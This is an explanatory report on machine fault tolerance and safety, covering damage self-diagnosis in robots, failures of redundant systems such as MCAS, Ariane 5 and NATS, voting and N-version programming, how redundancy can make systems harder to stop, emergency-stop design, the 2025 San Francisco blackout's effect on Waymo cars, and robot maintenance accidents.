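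Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, points out that a damaged robot's gait can do well in a short test and then get worse. Kim's method uses earlier simulations of longer walks to predict which gaits will keep working, then tests up to ten of them for about a second each. In 108 simulated tasks, it reduced the share of robots left with a very poor gait by 27.8 percentage points, compared with a method based on Cully and colleagues' work. Robots still walked poorly after a leg had broken or come off. The method needs the type and location of the damage as input, so something else would have to diagnose the robot first.

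*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a way for a robot to identify damage to its legs by comparing readings from a cheap motion sensor on its body with simulations of different missing or broken legs. The robot uses only its normal gait, because random test movements might damage it further. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, used a camera instead. It filmed a robot arm moving at random, and a neural network learned to predict what the arm would look like in any position. When the team fitted a bent part, the pictures no longer matched the predictions. Further training on new pictures brought the predictions closer to the pictures again.

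Maintenance crews need a diagnosis even if the robot can keep working without one, because damage can go unnoticed when a robot compensates well for it. If a four-legged robot spreads its weight over three legs, each carries a third more on average. The life of a ball bearing is inversely proportional to the cube of its load, so the bearings in those legs would last about 42% as long.

### When the checker is faulty

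All these methods depend on sensors, wiring and software that can themselves fail. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

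In both cases the other sensor was giving a very different reading, so comparing the two would have revealed the problem. Boeing had designed an alert for such disagreements, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which neither of these had. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The program still can't determine which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't have to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A machine that couldn't work without the measurement would need a third source for it.

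Monitoring systems in data centres have similar weaknesses. In *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused faults in AI servers to see whether the automatic repair system would handle them correctly. One fault made several sensors disappear, but the health check raised no alarm because it examined only the readings it received. In another test, the team lowered the alarm limit on a temperature sensor, and a small control computer reported dangerous heat in a server that was not overheating. The monitoring software accepted the report without comparing it with the actual temperature.

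Kulkarni and colleagues ran only four such tests and chose likely weak points, so the results don't show how common these errors are. But repair records suggest that the general problem is widespread. On one type of server, 49% of 72,550 repair requests involved a fault that had spread between hardware, its built-in software, the monitoring system and the system that orders repairs. Requests involving all four took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for those involving one. The operator's standard tests for three types of server covered only 20–25% of the ways the team expected faults to spread.

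### When can people trust a machine's report?

A machine's report on its own condition is more trustworthy if it is based on a comparison with something the fault cannot affect. Zheng and colleagues compare a suspect GPU with healthy ones because its own results can't show whether it is faulty. The soft wrist also needs an outside reference. Avtges and colleagues recalibrated it in tests with a separate force sensor, and they suggest that a robot could instead lift an object of known weight. Without such a reference, a damaged wrist could only compare its force estimates with one another, and these could all be wrong even if they agreed.

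A passing result is less reliable when the test misses more faults. In the example of 100,000 GPUs, the test that catches 99% of faults leaves only about one faulty GPU among the nearly 99,000 that pass. If the test missed 60% of faults, as the stress tests at ByteDance did, 60 faulty GPUs would pass. Passing would then lower a GPU's chance of being faulty only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,650.

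Operators can test a fault check by causing faults on purpose, as Meta did with its tool for hangs, and counting how many the check finds. The result applies only to the kinds of fault they try, and it can go out of date as the hardware ages. Operators also need to treat a missing report as a possible fault, because a dead sensor and a healthy machine can both produce no alarms.

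## Does redundancy make a machine safer, or harder to stop?

Detecting a failed part helps a machine little unless it has a spare, which redundancy provides. Redundancy works very well against failures that happen separately, as long as someone repairs each one before the next, but much less well against a flaw that all the copies share. It can also make a machine harder to stop, because equipment that keeps running after a fault may also keep running after a person switches part of it off.

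### Voting among three units

Two-out-of-three voting, which von Neumann used to correct wrong bits, can also keep a machine working after one of its three units breaks down. Let r be the chance that one unit works for a whole mission. If the units fail independently and the voting component never fails, the machine succeeds in two cases:

- all three units work, with probability r³
- exactly two work, with probability 3r²(1 − r), since any of the three could be the one that fails

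Adding these gives the machine's reliability:

R = 3r² − 2r³

If three units fail independently and the system follows the majority, units that are each 90% reliable make a system that is 97.2% reliable, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2.8%. If each unit is 50% reliable, voting changes nothing. If each is 40% reliable, the system is only 35.2% reliable, because two bad units will often outvote a good one.

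A unit's reliability falls as the mission gets longer, so the same three units can help on a short mission and do harm on a long one. With a constant failure rate and an MTBF of 1,000 hours per unit, the chances of success are:

| Length of mission | One unit | Two-out-of-three voting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 90.5% | 97.5% |
| 693 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 hours | 13.5% | 5.0% |

Without repair, the voting machine has a mean life of 833 hours, which is shorter than a single unit's. With three units running, the first fails after 333 hours on average. One of the other two fails about 500 hours later, and the vote then no longer works, even though one good unit remains.

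Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, showed that tripling small parts of a computer improves reliability more than tripling the whole machine. Their example is a computer with a 37% chance of completing its mission. Tripling it as one block lowers the chance to 31%. Dividing it into 60 equal modules and tripling each one raises the chance to 95%, because two failures then matter only if they hit the same module. But every module needs voters, which can also fail. With voters that are 99.9% reliable, the best possible result is about 98.8%, which takes 1,000 modules and about six times as much equipment as the original computer.

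### Redundancy without repair

Many machines can use redundant parts without a vote. If a cooling system has two pumps and either can do the whole job, it fails only when both are broken. Suppose each pump has an MTBF of 1,000 hours and both run all the time. On average, the first fails after 500 hours and the other lasts another 1,000, so the pair lasts 1,500 hours, only 50% longer than a single pump. Each additional pump adds less, and even ten would last only about 2,900 hours on average.

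Repair makes a far larger difference. If a technician takes an average of ten hours to fix a broken pump:

- one of the two pumps fails after about 500 hours of running together
- the other has a 1 in 101 chance of failing before the repair is finished
- both are therefore down for the first time after an average of 101 breakdowns, or about 51,500 hours

The pumps are no more durable than before, but the system lasts 34 times as long. If each repair took 500 hours because the parts had to come from abroad, the system's lifetime would fall to 2,500 hours.

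The calculation also assumes that someone notices the first failure, but a standby pump may fail without anyone noticing. The equipment that switches between units can fail too. Electronic Design's *Redundancy Promises High Reliability*, an article from the early years of spaceflight, describes the loss of a Courier communications satellite after the mechanism for choosing between two of its redundant systems broke. Duplicate computers worked better on the ground, where technicians could service one while the other ran.

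### Failures with a common cause

The 51,500-hour figure assumes that the pumps fail independently. If 10% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both at once, such as a flood or dirty oil, the average time to total failure drops to about 8,600 hours. Such an event happens every 10,000 hours on average, so faster repair or extra pumps that are also exposed to it could not raise the average above 10,000. Cutting repair time from ten hours to one would raise it only to about 9,800. Reducing the share of failures that disable both pumps from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to about 34,000.

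Maintenance can cause redundant parts to fail together. In 1983, mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet and left the same oil seals off each one. The oil leaked over the sea near Miami. The crew shut down one engine as a precaution, and the other two then failed. The aircraft landed only because the crew restarted the engine they had shut down.

Redundancy gives less protection against a design flaw, because every copy has the flaw from the start. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains how such a flaw destroyed a European rocket on its maiden flight. The rocket had two navigation units with identical hardware and software, one active and one ready to take over. Part of the software came from the slower Ariane 4 and did nothing useful after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds. During that time, it raised an error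 while converting a number related to horizontal speed to a 16-bit format, because the number was above the format's maximum of 32,767.

The designers had specified that a unit shut down after any such error and let the other take over, which is sensible when a chip fails at random. On this flight the backup shut down first, and the active unit did the same one 72-millisecond cycle later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break up. The hardware in both navigation units had been working, and the board pointed out that they could have kept supplying their best estimates.

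The same thing happened to British air traffic control in August 2023. NATS (2023), the company that runs most of it, reports that its flight-plan software had processed more than 15 million plans before receiving one with two places that shared a name, about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The software could not work out the British part of the route and stopped, as its designers intended. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feeds, but it ran the same program on the same plan, and both systems had stopped within 20 seconds.

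### Would different programs fail differently?

One possible answer is to have separate teams write separate programs, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to judge from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran each one on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

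Six of the students' programs never failed, and the others were right in more than 99% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases. Some shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

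Supporters of the method objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that a NASA study of 20 programs also found that failures were not independent, even though those programs were written with a method close to the one the critics preferred. They also report that voting was still useful. A single program failed about 700 times per million tests on average, while a group of three failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed only about once per million tests, based on the programs' individual failure rates.

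AI coding agents have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

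Varying the language gave surprisingly little protection. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting by three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. This threefold improvement is worthwhile if the extra programs are cheap, but it is far smaller than the improvement that independent failures would give.

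Voting is even harder to evaluate in systems that almost never fail. Showing by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take on the order of a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments also cannot justify the assumption that redundant programs fail independently at such low failure rates. An engineer who multiplies two tiny failure probabilities is therefore relying on a judgement about the design.

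### When a faulty unit sends conflicting messages

Voting among three computers works if a faulty one gives the others the same wrong answer. It can fail if the faulty computer sends different answers to the other two. A worn circuit may cause this by putting out a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1.

Suppose computers A, B and C control a vehicle by majority vote, and an obstacle is at the edge of their sensors' range. Based on their own readings, A votes to brake and B votes not to. C is faulty and sends "brake" to A and "don't brake" to B. A counts two votes for braking and B counts two against, so the two working computers do opposite things. Comparing what C sent them doesn't help, because if A and B disagree, A cannot tell whether C or B is at fault.

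A fourth computer, D, solves the problem if the computers also pass on what they received from one another. A, B and D then all hold the same three reports of what C sent and can apply the same rule to them. If C misreports what B sent, D's report will still confirm B's. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that withstanding f faults of this kind takes at least 3f + 1 computers, which means four for one fault and seven for two. Fewer are enough if each message carries a signature that a faulty computer can't forge.

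### Can backups make a system less safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are a normal result of building systems whose parts affect one another in unexpected ways and too quickly for people to step in. A backup adds parts and connections, so it can create new ways to fail. For example, the designers of the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit added metal plates at a late stage as a safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

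The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force brought extra radars into service to watch for missiles from Cuba. One of them falsely reported a launch towards Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view. An additional sensor gives more warning of a real attack but also adds a source of false alarms.

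Sagan later added that people may take less care when they know someone else is checking, or run a machine harder because it has a backup. Two independent inspectors who each catch 90% of faults together miss 1%. If each relaxes and catches only 60%, together they miss 16%, which is more than the 10% that one careful inspector would miss. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows the danger of trusting a backup too much. Each joint in its boosters had two rubber seals, and the second reassured some managers, but the cold had stiffened both by the morning of the launch.

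Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organizations that rarely have serious accidents. On US Navy aircraft carriers, many people with overlapping duties listened to the same radio channels and watched the same landings, and even junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw something wrong. Redundancy worked there because crews trained constantly and leaders rewarded people for reporting mistakes.

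Both sides chose their cases, so neither set of examples shows how often redundancy backfires. Commercial aviation provides better evidence because it has so many flights. Twin-engine airliners now routinely fly up to three hours from the nearest airport, which regulators allow only if engines of that type shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, if failures are independent, a ten-hour flight has a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing an engine, and the other engine then has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing within three hours. Both engines would therefore fail on about one flight in 42 million. In practice, fatal accidents from the independent failure of both engines are extremely rare.

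Airlines get this result by working to keep the engines' failures independent. Their rules for such flights discourage having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines, the mistake that nearly brought down the Eastern jet. Technicians also inspect the aircraft between flights. The record shows that redundancy can make a complex machine very safe when the machine is repaired often, which a robot on the seabed would not be.

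Perrow's point about closely connected systems still matters. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data from two sites disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the sites, and Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) attributes the flood to incompatible routers. The network became stable again when the contractor disconnected the two sites. Although the control centres were far apart, their shared network let one fault reach most of them. The router was not a backup, so the case is better evidence about shared connections than about redundancy.

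### Why fault tolerance makes stopping harder

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole machine. Engineers try to avoid such parts, but each one also gives a person a way to stop the machine. For example, removing a robot's only battery stops it, but if the robot can run on either of two batteries, someone has to remove both.

Redundancy makes a system both more reliable and harder to shut down, because every copy must fail before the system stops. Suppose a service runs at several sites, any one of which can keep it going, and each attempt to shut down a site has a 95% chance of success. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of shutting down the whole service is 95% with one site, 60% with ten and 0.6% with a hundred.

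Automatic recovery also makes a machine harder to stop. Software that manages large computer clusters commonly restarts a program that stops, whether it crashed or an operator killed it. Meta's training method drops a group of GPUs that stops responding and continues training on the rest. If an operator switched off one group because the training had gone wrong, the other 11 would continue. To stop the whole job, the operator has to use the software that manages it, and that software has to be working.

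Redundancy alone does not make a system hard to stop. A hundred servers that obey one administrator's command are almost as easy to stop as one. But the shared command channel is also a single point of failure, because a mistaken command or a stolen password could shut down every server. A shared power line or network also makes the servers both easy to stop and liable to fail together. A designer who wants the service to survive all of these failures will give each site its own power, network and administrators, but each of these changes removes a way to stop every server at once.

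### A separate stop circuit

Designers can keep a fault-tolerant machine stoppable by keeping the stop function separate from the fault-tolerant part. On many industrial robots, the emergency button opens a simple electrical circuit, which cuts power to the motors, and the brakes then clamp shut. The signal bypasses the computers that control the arm, so it works even if all of them issue the same wrong command. A broken wire in the circuit also stops the robot.

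When the boosters tore away from Ariane 5's main stage, the links between them broke and set off the rocket's self-destruct system. The system worked even though both navigation units had failed and the main computer was steering on meaningless data.

The stop circuit can also be redundant, but engineers often design its redundancy so that any disagreement stops the machine rather than keeping it running. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, that turned red if the two different programs controlling them disagreed.

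This makes missed stops less likely but false stops more common. The table compares four arrangements under the same assumptions: each channel fails to act in 1% of emergencies and wrongly signals a stop once a year, channels fail independently, and a technician fixes a faulty channel in eight hours.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to stop | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | One a year |
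| Two channels, either can stop the machine | 0.01% | Two a year |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2% | One in about 550 years |
| Three channels, any two can stop the machine | 0.03% | One in about 180 years |

Three channels are a good compromise, but they add equipment to test and repair. These figures, too, would no longer hold if a common cause made the switches fail together, for example if they all came from one faulty batch.

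Stopping a machine can be expensive even when it is the correct response. NATS concluded that its flight-plan system worked as it should when it stopped in 2023, because this kept wrong data away from controllers. There were no safety incidents, but automatic processing was down for six hours and airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights. An owner who loses that much each time has a reason to make the stop function less sensitive or bypass it.

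Being able to stop a system is also useful only if people can manage without it. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could cut power to the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft did this and landed safely. The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

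A stop button on one machine does little to stop a service that runs on copies at many sites. Each site could be fitted with a hardware timer that cuts the power unless it receives a permission signal every few minutes. People could then stop every site by ending the signal. This deliberately brings back a single point of failure, the transmitter. If it worked 99% of the time, the service would be down for about 88 hours a year. With three independent transmitters, any two of which were enough to keep the sites running, the service would be down for less than three hours a year, and people could still stop every site by switching off two of them. The timers would have no effect on a copy running on other hardware, and someone would have to keep checking that nobody had removed or bypassed them.

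## How do failures, power cuts and repairs endanger people?

Stopping a machine protects people only if it is harmless once stopped. A factory arm bolted to the floor usually is, because its brakes clamp when the power fails. But a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly making small corrections with its ankles and hips, so if its motors lose power, it falls and can hit people or objects nearby.

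### Stopping a robot that balances

Brakes on every joint would not prevent the fall. Suppose a robot is 1.7 metres tall, has its weight spread evenly from head to foot, and is leaning by three degrees when its joints lock. It would topple like a plank and hit the floor about 1.4 seconds later, with its head moving at 7 metres per second (25 km/h).

Engineers sort stops into three categories, which come from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

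| Category | What happens | State of the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power is cut at once, and any brakes clamp | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power is cut | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and hold it there | On |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the motors powered. Either usually works for a bolted-down arm. A balancing robot needs something like category 1, in which it kneels or sits down under power and then switches off. Its battery, sensors, computer and leg motors must keep working for a few more seconds, and one of them may be the part that has just failed, so the safe stop has to be fail-operational. The delay is also dangerous if the robot is crushing someone's hand.

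ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has a new edition. The first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), covers the robot itself, and the second covers its installation in a factory. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* describes both as thorough revisions of the 2011 versions. A robot still needs an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger when someone comes too close.

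The British standards body BSI notes in a proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless factory trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots does not apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

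ISO listed the standard in mid-2026 as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage with several votes still to come. Novanta, a parts supplier that sits on the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the finished standard is due around mid-2028. It will apply only in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, so it would not cover a humanoid that falls on a child at home.

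### The San Francisco blackout

A stopped machine can also endanger people by being in the way. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the city, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If its software is unsure, the car waits and asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day.

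The system coped for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level at about 5 p.m. The remote workers fell behind, and some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because the blackout had also hit its own facilities.

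Such a backlog can build up quickly. If ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will block its lane for five minutes. Waymo has not published its actual staffing, and its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars when city supervisors asked in March 2026.

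Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the blackout, nearly two for every car in the area. It says this total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, so the blackout did not cause every stop. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. This fits the figure from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, which counted at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted stops rather than cars.

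A few stalled cars caused most of the known harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Police or fire crews had to move at least two cars. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned the company's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

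Stopping to wait for advice is a reasonable fail-safe response when one self-driving car cannot work out how to proceed. The blackout caused this problem in many cars at once, which overloaded the remote workers who were supposed to help, and the cars also got in one another's way. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately.

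### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests from its cars about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out for its cars, which reduces the number of requests. This should prevent many of the stalls, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. Without a check, a car that misjudges a dark junction is more likely to drive into it.

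An earthquake would be a harder test, since it could damage the mobile network as well as the power supply. Cars might then be unable to receive the blackout warning or reach a remote worker. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that if a company fails to handle a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the agency's rule-making needed to address.

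California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules in April 2026, some of which implement a law that predates the blackout. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Officials can also declare an area closed, and the company then has two minutes to order its cars out. A car stuck in traffic may be unable to leave even if it receives the order in time.

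Another law, SB 1246, followed on 30 September. It allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and from 2028 it requires more support from remote drivers and local staff, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The June version of the bill, as published by CalMatters, also required enough communications capacity for the most remote-help sessions that might run at once. That capacity would help in a surge like December's if enough workers were on duty to take the calls.

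Waymo can also withdraw its cars in bad conditions, as it did in the Bay Area on 18 November 2026 because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). This keeps empty cars out of rescuers' way, but passengers who rely on the service lose it during an emergency.

### Accidents with industrial robots

Deaths from industrial robots are rare, and many happen during maintenance. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words related to robots and found 41 deaths, or about 1.6 a year. Most involved stationary robots, and in many cases the robot struck a worker during maintenance. The true number may be higher, because a keyword search misses reports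 that describe the robot only as "a machine".

*Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a 1984 death in which the back of a robot pinned a worker against a steel safety bar. The robot took hot metal parts out of a machine. The man had 15 years of experience in die-casting and had finished a week of robot training three weeks earlier.

Injuries are more common than deaths. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents, with 93 injuries, in the severe injury reports that American employers sent to OSHA, the federal safety regulator, from 2015 to 2022. Many of the injuries were amputated fingers and broken bones. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators from 2009 to 2019, with 27 to 49 in a typical year. All but 14 were in manufacturing.

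South Korea had roughly 300,000 industrial robots at the end of that period, so each year about one robot in 6,000 to 11,000 injured someone. But the risk to workers depends on the hours they spend within a robot's reach, which none of these studies measured. The figures also come almost entirely from fenced-off arms and simple mobile robots, so they provide very little evidence about humanoids.

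### Locking out the power

A fence protects most factory workers from a robot, but a technician has to go inside it to make repairs. Pressing the emergency stop first is not enough, because a colleague who doesn't know that anyone is inside can reset it. Factories therefore use a procedure called lockout:

1. The technician warns everyone who works with the machine and shuts it down in the normal way.
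2. The technician disconnects every source of energy, including compressed air and hydraulic pressure as well as electricity.
3. Each person who will work on the machine puts a padlock on the disconnected switch and keeps the key.
4. They release any stored energy, for example by letting out the pressure and lowering or propping up a raised arm.
5. They try to start the machine, to make sure that it is dead.

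Under OSHA's lockout rules, nobody can restore a machine's power until every worker has removed their own lock. OSHA estimates that following these rules prevents 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year in the United States, across all kinds of machines.

Workers can cause a disaster if they don't know that a machine is under repair, as happened on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The day shift had taken a safety valve off a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. When another pump failed that night, the operators started the first pump, unaware that the valve was missing. Gas leaked out and exploded, and 167 people died.

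Some jobs cannot be done under lockout because they need the power on. A technician who is teaching an arm a new movement, or looking for a fault that appears only when it moves, may have to stand beside it. The arm then normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the technician holds a switch halfway down. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it in panic stops the arm.

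Battery-powered robots are harder to lock out. A technician can unplug the battery, but a balancing robot will fall unless it is first seated or hung from a hoist. The battery remains dangerous even after removal. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells battery testing, says that some safety standards treat a 1 kilowatt-hour battery as large and that a humanoid's can be several times that size. A cell that overheats can release toxic gas and make neighbouring cells overheat. Exponent expects robot makers to face the same problems as makers of electric bikes and scooters, some of whose batteries caught fire because of defects, water or poor protection between cells.

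### When maintenance causes the failure

Maintenance mistakes can also endanger people who were not there when the work was done. In 1990 the windscreen of a British Airways jet blew out at about 5,300 metres, and the rush of air pulled the captain halfway out, though he survived. A maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen the day before with 84 bolts that were slightly too thin.

Software has the same problem. Google's engineers write in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that changes to a running system cause roughly 70% of outages. A series of failures in November 2026 fits this pattern. The table combines the causes given by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, with the router fault behind the FAA's ground stop:

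| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, which surfaced during a server upgrade |
| 13 November | FAA | A flood of data while a contractor was installing a router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Security patches that stopped some systems from restarting |

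At least four of the five failures involved a repair, an upgrade or an update. The FAA failure came closest to endangering lives. Even with departures stopped, aircraft already flying still needed radar and radio.

Many people suspected that AI or hackers had caused the outages. Officials linked only the NSA's outage to AI, and only indirectly. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organizations rushed to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some of the NSA's systems did "not come back up" after this patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues do not report that patching caused the other outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure, and the government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

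Even a low risk per update adds up. If one update in 1,000 causes a serious outage, an organization that installs ten a week has a 41% chance of at least one outage in a year. At 20 a week, the chance is 65%. Leaving flaws unpatched is also risky, so organizations usually install each update on a few machines first and watch them before updating the rest.

The same precaution would make sense for a fleet of robots, since one bad update could make every robot fall or freeze on the same day. But it would not catch every faulty update. Microsoft began installing its faulty fix in the summer and the defect caused no major outage until November, so a trial of a week or two would probably have missed it.

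### Is a fragile machine a safe one?

A robot that is weak or often breaks down can still hurt people, though a light, slow arm carries less energy than a heavy, fast one. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore puts small, weak and slow robots in a separate class with less demanding requirements for their safety controls.

A small force can cause a serious injury if it acts on a small area. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, feels mild from a flat plate the size of a palm. The same push through a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre produces about 5,000 times the pressure. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests by the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot arm pressed tools into artificial skin and lamb tissue. The arm caused deep wounds when its collision detection was switched off.

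People near such an arm therefore depend on its sensors as well as its low strength, and sensor readings drift over time. If a force sensor reads 30% too low, an arm that should stop at 50 newtons will not stop until it is pushing with about 71 newtons. This fault may not show during the arm's normal work.

Worn brakes are dangerous in a similar way. Factories often put a light beam around a robot, which stops it when someone walks through. The beam has to be far enough away for the arm to stop before the person arrives, and engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the electronics take 0.1 seconds to respond and the brakes take another 0.4:

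- the beam must be at least 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres from the danger area, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand
- if wear doubles the braking time, the arm takes 0.9 seconds to stop, and the distance should be 1.44 metres
- if nobody moves the beam, a person can walk 0.64 metres into the danger area while the arm is still moving

The arm is more dangerous than when it was new because it has deteriorated. If someone regularly measured its stopping time, they would catch the problem.

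A fragile machine also needs more repairs, and each repair can bring a technician within the machine's reach. The imaginary forty-joint robot with an MTBF of 500 hours would break down about 17 times in a year of continuous work. At eight hours per repair, technicians would spend about 140 hours a year working on it, compared with 14 hours for a robot ten times as reliable.

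## Can robots repair themselves and one another?

Robots can do some simple upkeep without help, such as recharging themselves or changing a worn tool. They do it well when engineers have planned the job and built the equipment for it. Finding and fixing faults that nobody planned for is still mostly a job for people, as is making spare parts.

### Recharging and changing batteries

In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots in Bristol that drove into a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Robot vacuum cleaners have also driven themselves to their chargers since the early 2000s, and many warehouse robots do the same. A person still has to free a robot that gets stuck on the way or clean its charging contacts.

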